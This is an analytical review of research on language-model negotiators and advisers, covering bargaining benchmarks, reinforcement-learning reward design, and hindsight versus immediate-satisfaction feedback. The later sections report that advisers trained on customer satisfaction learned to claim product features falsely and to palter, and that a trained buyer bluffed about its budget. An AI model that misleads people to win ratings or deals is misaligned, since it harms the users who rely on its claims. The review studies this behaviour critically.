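Two sides that negotiate only over a price cannot make trades that increase their combined payoff. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) made such trades possible by including two issues in some games. The two sides may want opposite things on an issue, or they may want the same thing without knowing it. They may also weight the issues differently, in which case both can get more than half of what they want.

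Suppose a buyer and a seller negotiate over price and warranty. The buyer puts a weight of 0.3 on price and 0.7 on warranty, and the seller has the opposite weights. If they split each issue evenly, both score 0.5. If the buyer gets the full warranty and the seller gets the full price, both score 0.7. Neither knows the other's weights, so they have to discover this trade through their offers. The evaluator knows both sets of weights and can check whether the final contract is efficient, meaning that no other contract would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

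Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, built a much larger version around the sale of a car. The contract has ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, colour and warranty. A program draws each side's weights at random, within sensible constraints (the buyer always prefers a lower price), and adds up the weighted terms to get a utility. The researchers then rescale it:

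score = (utility of the contract − utility of walking away) / (utility of the ideal contract − utility of walking away).

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than if it had left the negotiation, and 1 means it got everything it wanted. In some conditions, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B playing both roles.

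Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero, but the seller's loss is less than two, so the safer conclusion is that the information did not help the seller. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same gain for the buyer and a smaller loss for the seller.

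In their reasoning, informed agents named the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but then moved towards them without asking for enough in return. On average, the final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and deals where the buyer did. The final price followed the first price anyone mentioned far more closely than it followed either side's weights.

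Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making agents fill in a template before every offer, stating what they would concede, what they would demand and the whole package. Each package looked sensible on its own, but together they did not form a plan. In one exchange, the buyer accepted a larger down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller responded by adding accessories and asking for the trade-in value to go back to $5,000. The template did not make contracts more efficient.

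Two features of the test may exaggerate the problem. The researchers told agents that "Making a deal is important!" and urged them to reach agreement, although they also told informed agents to use what they knew for their own gain. They also set the payoff for walking away equal to that of the worst contract in an agent's permitted range, so nearly any permitted deal was better than none, and a seller who gave in too easily was seldom worse off than one who left.

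Evidence from newer models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits, and this closed only 1% of the gap to the reference strategy. When they told it the actual traits, it did slightly better than the reference. This suggests the model could act on traits it knew for certain but not on probabilities. In their further experiments, however, revealing hidden information closed only a limited part of the gap. A good evaluation should therefore score what a model infers about its counterpart separately from how much it gains by using those inferences.

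### Settings that change the result

The effect of who opens can be mistaken for a difference in skill. In the tournament, the seller always posted the first price, and sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. Games between two copies of the same model show how much of this comes from the role. The seller took 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 played itself, but 67.7% when o3 did. The seller's advantage evidently depends on how well a model exploits it. Having each model play both roles makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not separate the effect of selling from the effect of going first. Zhang and colleagues vary who sells and who goes first independently.

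Deadlines matter even more when the model cannot see how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.1-chat, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When agents knew only the total time allowed, they closed 12 of 300 deals, or 4%. When they also saw the time remaining at each turn, they closed 97 of 300, or 32%, with offers of similar quality. Much of the difficulty was therefore in tracking time, which an evaluator who saw only the 4% might mistake for an inability to bargain.

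An outside option is what a player can get by walking away. Bergemann and colleagues set it at zero, which is simple but rarely realistic. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 can get the same item elsewhere for 85. Walking away is then worth 15 and a deal at 90 is worth only 10, so the deal leaves the buyer 5 worse off. The buyer's real limit is 85, and a scoring program that still uses 100 would wrongly reward the deal at 90.

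Zhang and colleagues include outside options of varying value in a commercial version of their test, where the model acts as a merchant with resale prices and costs. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best of the simple programs, although both walked away equally often. Claude missed 29% of the feasible profit. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, missed 80%, walked away from about two-thirds of the negotiations, and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

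A test with several sellers can also vary the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which shopping agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. A customer's payoff is the value of the order minus its price, and the value counts only if the order meets every requirement. In a test with three competing proposals, every model favoured the first to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. The researchers describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

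Taking the first offer is harmless if the others are no better, but the agent cannot know that without looking. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why longer lists of search results left customers worse off. Going from three results to 100 reduced the customers' total payoff by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. In any case, a test can easily address the habit by shuffling the order of the offers and making sure that the best one often arrives late.

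### What the games leave out

The players in these tests receive their goals in advance, as a price limit or a list of priorities, whereas real buyers often work out what they want during the negotiation. The games also limit players to a fixed set of moves, such as offering, accepting and quitting. A real company in a dispute with a supplier might also redesign the product, bring in a partner or wait for the market to change.

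Most of the games also end with the deal, so a player loses nothing by making an enemy. The market that Bansal and colleagues simulate is also static, with no learning from past transactions. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by linking negotiations into longer sessions, in which a merchant carries its cash and its beliefs about suppliers from one deal to the next and can go bankrupt. Five of the seven models survived every session, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them. The sessions are few, but they show small errors adding up to bankruptcy, which separate games cannot show.

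Finally, the test involves no human negotiators. The seller that opened at three times its own limit did best in the tournament, but all its buyers were language models. A human buyer might dismiss the offer, take offence or shop elsewhere, and we can't tell which from these results.

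## Training a negotiator on a task reward

A score that a program can compute for a test can also serve as a reward in training. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to turn Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters, into a very hard bargainer. The model acted as a buyer and haggled over Amazon products with a seller played by another copy of the same model. The researchers trained it on 802 products and kept 128 others for testing.

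Only the buyer learned. A program blocked any move that broke the seller's cost limit, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes about its costs. A negotiation lasted at most six rounds. In each of 60 training steps, the buyer negotiated eight times for each of 64 products, and GRPO compared the eight attempts with one another. The researchers gave the buyer no example negotiations and set the drift penalty to zero.

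### What the reward pays for

The buyer's budget and the seller's cost are their reservation prices. If the two sides agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

clipped to the range from −1 to 1. If they do not agree, it is 0.

When a deal can benefit both sides, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. For example, one test product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. If they agree on $30, the buyer is $26 under budget and the reward is 26 / 32.76 = 0.79. If they agree on $56, the reward is zero, the same as for walking away.

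When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, every deal scores exactly −1. If the budget is 100 and the cost is 110, the seller cannot accept less than 110, so the best deal the buyer can get scores (100 − 110) / 10 = −1. At a price of 115 the ratio is −1.5, which is clipped to −1. The same holds for other budgets and costs, because the price is at least the cost and the buyer therefore overspends by at least the gap between cost and budget. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty in these cases as lying between −1 and 0 and giving the buyer a direction to follow, but under the formula the penalty is the same for every such deal. An offer above the budget also scores −1 and ends the negotiation, as does a badly formatted reply.

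The flat penalty probably does little harm. Quitting scores 0, so the buyer still learns to quit, and GRPO lacks a signal only when all eight attempts at a product end the same way. The flat penalty also makes one result easier to interpret. At the start of training, the average reward in the hopeless negotiations was −0.438. Each could score only −1 or 0, so the buyer must have incurred a penalty in about 44% of them. Training moved that average towards zero.

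### Four phases of learning

Liu and colleagues tracked the buyer's first offer as a fraction of its budget, along with the deal rate, the surplus share and the length of negotiations. Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 steps it learned to open much lower, because cheaper deals score higher, and its surplus share rose.

Between steps 12 and 20, the buyer's offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. The deal rate hit its lowest point and negotiations grew longer. The reward stalled because a few excellent deals only offset the growing number of negotiations that ended without a deal and earned zero. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer raised its first offers slightly, and the deal rate rose again. After step 30, the first offers fell again, but the deal rate held at about 90% and the reward kept climbing.

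The researchers credit this last phase to "advanced persuasion", by which they mean that the buyer had learned to keep the seller talking and wear it down over more rounds. Their own breakdown of negotiation length counts against this. When a deal was possible, negotiations were longest around step 20 and later settled at a shorter length. Only negotiations where no deal was possible stayed long. The buyer was therefore getting its best prices in shorter conversations than those during the deadlock.

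In the cologne negotiation, for example, the untrained buyer offers $50, the seller asks for $60, and the buyer jumps to its full budget of $56, which the seller accepts. The trained buyer opens at $10 and says its budget is tight. The seller refuses but volunteers that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and the seller accepts when the buyer offers $30 and says it can go no higher.

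The seller had named the final price in its first reply, before the buyer had done much persuading. The buyer's last line was also untrue, since the buyer had another $26 to spend. A reward based only on price reinforces such bluffs too. The researchers chose this one negotiation as an illustration, but it fits the breakdown of lengths better than the persuasion explanation.

### Scores with new products and new sellers

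The researchers then ran four negotiations over each of the 128 test products, still against the Qwen seller. The table includes the strongest of the untrained models they compared. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0% |
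| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |

The trained buyer closes the same share of deals as GPT-5.4 but earns nearly double the reward, entirely because it gets better prices. Better prices also account for about 0.55 of the 0.75 rise in reward over the untrained model, while fewer penalties account for 0.16 and extra deals for 0.04. This breakdown values the extra deals at the untrained model's share of the surplus.

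The comparison favours the trained buyer, which had already negotiated with this seller about 30,000 times, while the other models had never done so. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the buyers against a seller played by GPT-5.4, and against the Qwen seller with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything.

| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 buyer | Deal rate, trained buyer | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 buyer |
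|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.227 | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 0.026 | 40.0% | 6.6% |

The trained buyer comes out ahead in every row, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The researchers give two sets of GPT-5.4 scores for the insulting and unyielding sellers. The table uses the higher scores, from their detailed results; the lower ones are 0.126 and −0.001. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, they report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's reward and its surplus share in completed deals. Both cannot be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and scored zero. Either the reward was about 0.31, or the share in completed deals was about 0.54. If the reward is the wrong figure, the same correction would lower GPT-5.4's reward to about 0.17, and the trained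 buyer would still be ahead.

The buyer's drop in reward from 0.766 to 0.408, when it met a different model, is the more informative result. It also lost a quarter of its negotiations, while the GPT-5.4 buyer lost 9%. Some of the drop reflects a tougher seller, since GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer also halved. The trained buyer still had a large advantage, so it had learned something more general than the habits of one opponent. The three hostile sellers add less evidence on this point because they were the same model it had trained against, under different instructions.

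### A training run that ended where it began

Bergemann and colleagues also trained negotiators in the environment they had built for their tournament, and got a very different result. They started with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach them to imitate examples from negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had played against itself. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO against GPT-4.1, randomly assigning them to buy or sell.

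They tested each version as buyer and seller, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training. The next table covers negotiations against GPT-4.1 in which a deal was possible. Each entry gives the deal rate, the surplus share in completed deals, and the product of the two, calculated before rounding.

| Model and role | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
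|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% × 22% = 16% | 86% × 41% = 35% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% × 33% = 26% | 70% × 61% = 43% | 78% × 32% = 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% × 23% = 23% | 72% × 45% = 32% | 96% × 22% = 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% × 39% = 38% | 49% × 58% = 29% | 99% × 40% = 40% |

Supervised training roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases. It also made three of the four negotiators close fewer deals, and the 14B seller lost half of its negotiations. The 8B buyer was the exception, perhaps because it had been so weak that learning to negotiate coherently improved both measures. Reinforcement learning then reversed both the drop in deals and the gains in surplus, leaving most of the final figures within two percentage points of the untrained model's.

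The gains from supervised training also held against o3-mini. They were largest on goods with a low buyer's limit, where the untrained models had been weakest. On the cheapest fifth of these, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Bergemann and colleagues infer that the models had learned to scale their offers to the item's value. Memorised prices would not have produced that pattern. Reinforcement learning undid this improvement too.

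### What walking away is worth

The researchers trace the reversal to their reward, which adds up four parts:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility.

The first two parts reward commands that the program can read and run. Consistency rewards a model for not accepting an offer worse than one it has already rejected, and for not proposing terms worse than ones the other side has already rejected. Utility is the surplus share if there is a deal and 0 if there is none. Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and the maximum total reward is 2.5.

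Utility never falls below zero, so a seller with a cost of 60 who accepts 55 gets 0, the same as for walking away. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards closing deals, because only a deal can earn anything and a bad one isn't penalized. Liu and colleagues used a reward that gives the bad deal −1.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the missing penalty leading to bad deals. In negotiations where no deal could benefit both sides, the untrained 8B seller broke its own limit 4% of the time against each opponent. Supervised training cut this to 0.5% against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 4% and 6.5%, respectively. Each figure comes from 400 negotiations, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall and the later rise. But the 14B seller, trained on the same reward, stayed at or below 0.25%, so the missing penalty does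 not always lead to bad deals.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of the lost surplus. The product in the table is the average utility in negotiations where a deal was possible, with failures counted as zero. Reinforcement learning was supposed to raise this average, but it fell between the second and third columns for every negotiator except the 14B seller. The results against o3-mini follow the same pattern. Maximizing utility alone would have given the other three negotiators no reason to abandon the supervised strategy, whatever the reward for walking away. For the 14B seller, closing twice as many deals more than made up for the surplus it gave up.

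The other parts of the reward may have mattered more. Failing one consistency check lowers the reward by 0.25, as much as losing a quarter of the surplus. A negotiator who accepts the first tolerable offer is very unlikely to fail these checks, but one who holds out and later gives in will often fail them. The reward would therefore favour quick agreement at a mediocre price. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why the models returned almost exactly to their untrained results, especially since the drift penalty was meant to keep them close to the supervised version.

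The two projects also differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast between them to the walk-away reward. One trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a weak seller, with no supervised stage, while the other trained smaller models in both roles against a stronger opponent. A clean test would compare training runs that differ only in the penalty.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend explicitly penalising models for breaking their own limits, training them against a wider range of opponents, and first training them to stay within their limits before training them to maximise surplus. The penalty is the easiest to justify, because a negotiator always knows its own limit and so never has a good reason to break it.

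Trying to break deadlock by penalizing a model for failed negotiations would be riskier. If the reward for no deal were −0.3, a buyer with a limit of 100, facing a seller with a limit of 60, would score (100 − 110) / 40 = −0.25 for paying 110. The buyer would therefore score higher by overpaying than by walking away, unless a separate penalty ruled that out. The reward for leaving should equal the value of the buyer's outside option. The 30B buyer got through its deadlock without any penalty for failed negotiations.

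### Do the gains carry over to other games?

A model that has become better at strategic reasoning should also do better in games it has not practised. Neither bargaining project tested this, but two other projects did, using simpler games for training.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on two word games. In the cooperative game, a speaker names features of an object one at a time, and both players earn more if the listener identifies the object quickly. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess the word first. The models began by imitating example dialogues, then learned from the outcomes of games against themselves.

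The FoPO method modifies the PPO algorithm, which improves each player as though the other's behaviour were fixed. FoPO adds a correction that multiplies the effect a change in a player's behaviour would have on the opponent's next update by how much the player's own result depends on what the opponent does. Training therefore favours moves that stay good after the opponent adapts to them.

The researchers tested the models on seven unfamiliar games, including an auction and a game about dividing money. The scores below are averages over these seven games, for models trained on both word games.

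| Model | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO | Imitation, then FoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.5 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 64.3 |

The untrained figures are averages recalculated from the seven individual scores. For untrained Qwen3-14B, Wang and colleagues report an average of 51.49, which does not match those scores and would make the gain from FoPO look twice as large as it is.

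About two-thirds of Llama's gain and half of Qwen's came from imitation, before the models received any reward. Some of Llama's gain also had little to do with anticipating an opponent. Imitating games of Twenty Questions, in which one player only answers the other's questions, raised its average to 55.2. The same training lowered Qwen's average to 55.1, so Qwen's benefit seems to depend on the strategic content of the games.

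The averages also hide large differences between games. After FoPO training on both word games, Llama's score rose from 69.6 to 98.4 in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but fell from 28.9 to 13.3 in the auction, which is probably the closest of the seven games to haggling over a price. Qwen's auction score barely changed.

The second project tested transfer more widely. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The winner earned +1, the loser −1, and a draw gave both 0, so even in the negotiation game no deal could benefit both sides.

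When a model plays both sides of a game, an advantage built into one role can be mistaken for skill. *SPIRAL* corrects for this by keeping a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracting it from the reward. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win worth +1 counts as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning before each move, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

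With the adjustment, training on the three games improved results on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 39.5% to 49.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Both are base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Models that had already received further training gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Much of what the base models learned from the games may therefore be what ordinary further training also teaches, such as working through a problem in steps.

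The results in games support the same conclusion. The researchers measured win rates against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash in the three training games and three new ones.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average over six games | Negotiation | New game of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.7% | 15.6% | 49.6% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 52.9% | 30.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained on negotiation | 48.6% | 39.1% | 82.8% |
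| Trained on all three games | 59.5% | 33.2% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 57.6% | 46.2% | 75.5% |

The improvement is dramatic over the base model but averages two points over the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which negotiates better than the model that specialised in negotiation. The researchers suggest that each game develops its own skill, and that negotiation teaches the strategic skill needed for deception. But training on noughts and crosses improved the deception score almost as much, which looks more like the model getting better at text-based games in general than the transfer of a particular skill.

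In a third approach, the trained model only advises another model, which does the acting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, trained a small model to suggest strategies in this way. In difficult social conversations, the suggestions raised GPT-4o's score for reaching its goals from 6.27 to 7.78 out of 10. However, GPT-4o also judged which suggestions were helpful during training and scored the final conversations, so the gain may partly reflect its biases as a judge. EPO was also tested on simulated household tasks, where a program checks the result. On unfamiliar variations of these tasks, training with reinforcement learning after imitation raised the score by 2.5 points when GPT-4o was the acting model and by 3.7 points when a smaller model was. These tasks have no opponent, so the results provide little evidence about strategy.

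### Better reasoning or a lower opening offer?

Liu and colleagues conclude that their buyer developed "sophisticated strategic logic". A simpler account is that it learned to open very low and then raise its offers in time to close the deal. Early in training, the first offers changed along with the surplus share, and most of the improvement in reward came from better prices. In the cologne example, one low offer got the seller to drop from a list price of $70 to $30. The simpler account also explains why models that reason at length closed just as many deals but paid more. They could work out that an offer was acceptable, but they hadn't learned how low this seller would go.

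Opening low cannot fully explain the buyer's success in the fourth phase, because the same tactic failed in the second. Something else had improved between the two phases. Learning how fast to concede within six rounds would be enough to explain the difference, without any gain in persuasion or understanding of the seller. The buyer also became much better at staying within its budget, which made it more reliable but is hardly a sign of deeper strategy.

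Experiments could separate these explanations. The researchers could pair the trained buyer's sequence of offers with bland messages and measure how much of the surplus the buyer still captures. They could also run a simple program that opens at a fifth of its budget, as the trained buyer did for the cologne, and then concedes on a fixed schedule. If the program did nearly as well, better reasoning could explain little of the trained buyer's success. If the trained buyer did much better, particularly against sellers with unusual costs, the case for better reasoning would be far stronger.

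The difference matters a great deal for advice, though it matters little to someone who wants this model to buy cologne from this kind of seller, since they save the same money either way. The seller's cost in that example was only 41% of the buyer's budget, which left room for an extreme opening offer. A house buyer whose limit is 5% above the seller's would gain nothing by offering a fifth of that limit, and could lose the house.

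## Testing whether preference training helps the person advised

A model that haggles can learn from the prices it gets, but a model that gives advice is usually trained on what people think of the advice. Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether this training helps the person advised. They trained some small models to advise customers using how satisfied the customers felt at the end of the conversation, and others using how satisfied they felt after finding out what they had bought. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

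### Hidden facts and the cost of a bad purchase

The experiment has three settings: a shop, a restaurant guide and a website for online courses. Each covers ten categories, such as laptops, Thai restaurants or data science courses. A customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the adviser can see the table of features, and some of its entries are unspecified. In some versions the customer cannot see the prices either.

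The customer's true utility depends on the purchase:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid

In one example, a customer needs a television that can play 3D films. Set A costs $1,807 and set B costs $1,475, and both can play them. Set C costs $953, but its listing does not say whether it can. Buying B scores 1,475 / 1,475 = 1, and buying A scores 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82. If C cannot play 3D films, buying it scores −1. The adviser trained on immediate satisfaction told the customer that all three sets could play 3D films and that C was the cheapest, so the customer bought C. The hindsight-trained adviser mentioned that C's listing did not say, and the customer bought B.

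The formula punishes a useless purchase much more than an expensive one. A customer who pays twice as much as necessary still scores 0.5, which beats leaving the shop. C is therefore a poor gamble unless it is at least 85% likely to play 3D films. (If it does, B was overpriced and scores only 0.65.)

### Foresight and hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues call feedback at the end of a conversation foresight, because the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out:

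foresight value = average utility over the outcomes that the customer expects after the conversation.

For hindsight feedback, a world model, which here is a language model that simulates what happens next, supplies an outcome before the evaluator judges:

hindsight value = average utility over outcomes that the world model simulates without seeing the conversation.

Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the adviser admits this, the customer leaves and scores 0 by either measure. If the adviser claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so foresight feedback rewards the lie. Hindsight feedback penalises it with a value of −1, assuming that the world model gets the resolution right.

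An adviser can raise the foresight value by leading the customer to a better purchase or by making a bad purchase sound better. Hindsight feedback is meant to reward only the better purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model is inaccurate. If the model overestimates how many cheap televisions have 8K, the error is the same whatever the adviser tells the customer, so the adviser gains nothing by lying about it.

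The problem may extend well beyond shopping. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, argues that judgements of a single session reward agreement and smooth conversation, even when discomfort or disagreement would serve the user better. Someone about to make a bad offer for a house needs a model that objects, but may well rate it lower for objecting.

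### Where the argument can fail

The argument requires a world model that the adviser's claims do not affect. If a language model reads the transcript before simulating the outcome, it may treat the adviser's claims as true, and then the false claim about 8K is rewarded again. The conversation is easy to leave out when the outcome depends on a product's specifications, but harder to leave out in a negotiation, where the outcome depends partly on what the advisee now believes and says to the other side.

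Errors in the simulation can also do harm even if the adviser never lies. The adviser cannot change the outcome the world model predicts for a given action, but it influences which action the advisee takes, so training will favour actions the world model overrates. Suppose a simulated house seller accepts low offers more often than real sellers do. Hindsight feedback would then teach the adviser to recommend recklessly low offers, even if every factual claim in its advice were true.

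Customers may also never learn about the options they turned down, because most of the hindsight training used partial hindsight, which does not reveal them. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A at $950 and option B at $770 both have them. The hindsight-trained adviser said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores 770 / 950 = 0.81, and the customer would probably give a good rating, since the dishwasher has the racks they wanted. Full hindsight, which the researchers also tested, would show the customer that B had them too.

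Liang and colleagues support their method with a theorem, but it covers a different problem, which is stopping the simulation too early. Say that each period's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that a reward one period later counts for γ times as much. If the evaluator sees N periods of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two courses of action is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

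With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.13 for N = 40, so longer hindsight is better if the consequences shown are the real ones. The theorem does not limit the harm from a simulator that gets those consequences wrong.

### Results with simulated customers

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. For each comparison, it read conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the more satisfying service. Training used 10,000 comparisons in each setting. The table shows Llama-2-7B's results in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

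| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that failed their requirement, while giving the adviser almost perfect ratings. Utility fell during training as satisfaction rose, so the training itself caused the harm. Satisfaction and utility also diverged with Llama-3-8B in the restaurant and course settings.

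PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers and can move further towards answers the reward model overrates. The last row supports the claim that the world model need not be very good. Llama-2-7B simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but the adviser trained on its simulations still achieved positive utility.

These customers were language models, so Liang and colleagues checked how closely they resembled people. Thirty participants judged each of ten pairs of shops, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten. Its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, however, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still agree on all ten about once in 20 attempts.

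### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight. They drew ten shopping scenarios from their test set and randomly assigned ten people to each version in each scenario. Each participant had a requirement to meet and could ask about the feature or the price. The model had generated its replies in advance.

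After deciding whether to buy, participants gave an immediate rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second, hindsight rating. Buyers then chose to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
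| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, which is well within chance, so an evaluator who used only those ratings would have judged the two advisers equal. The differences in utility and hindsight rating are both more than five standard errors from zero. Hindsight ratings can reflect luck, but luck had little effect here because the adviser's table already contained most of the facts that decided the outcome.

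The correlation between immediate rating and true utility was statistically significant for the hindsight-trained adviser (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). With 100 people per adviser, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. Liang and colleagues describe the hindsight-trained adviser's correlation as strong, which is generous, since ratings account for about 12% of the variation in utility. The difference between the two correlations is only borderline significant. Hindsight training made the advice much better, but a customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation remained a weak guide to whether that customer had done well.

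People who used the same adviser in the same scenario saw the same prepared replies, so the study has less independent evidence than a sample of 200 would normally provide. But the hindsight-trained adviser consistently did better across scenarios, so one or two unusual products are unlikely to explain the result.

The study had no group that shopped without advice and none that used the model as it was before training. It therefore shows that training on hindsight feedback works better than training on immediate feedback, but does not measure how much either adviser helps. Buying nothing scores 0, which provides one baseline. Customers of the adviser trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse, though by slightly less than two standard errors.

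### What the advisers learned to say

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same research group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined how the advisers' replies had changed. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They then recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

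| What the adviser's table shows | Claims the feature, before training | Claims the feature, after training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made true claims slightly more common and false or unsupported claims much more common, so a yes from the adviser became much weaker evidence of a confirmed feature. If the three cases are equally likely, a customer should put the chance of a confirmed feature at 33% before the adviser answers. A yes from the untrained model should raise this to 73%, but a yes from the trained one only to 39%.

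The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it treated as true. They conclude that training did little to confuse it about the facts and mainly made its replies depend less on them.

Some of the harm came from paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 after, controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. These figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because a language model labelled the replies and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

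### An earlier experiment and its flaws

Researchers had seen ratings and quality diverge before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

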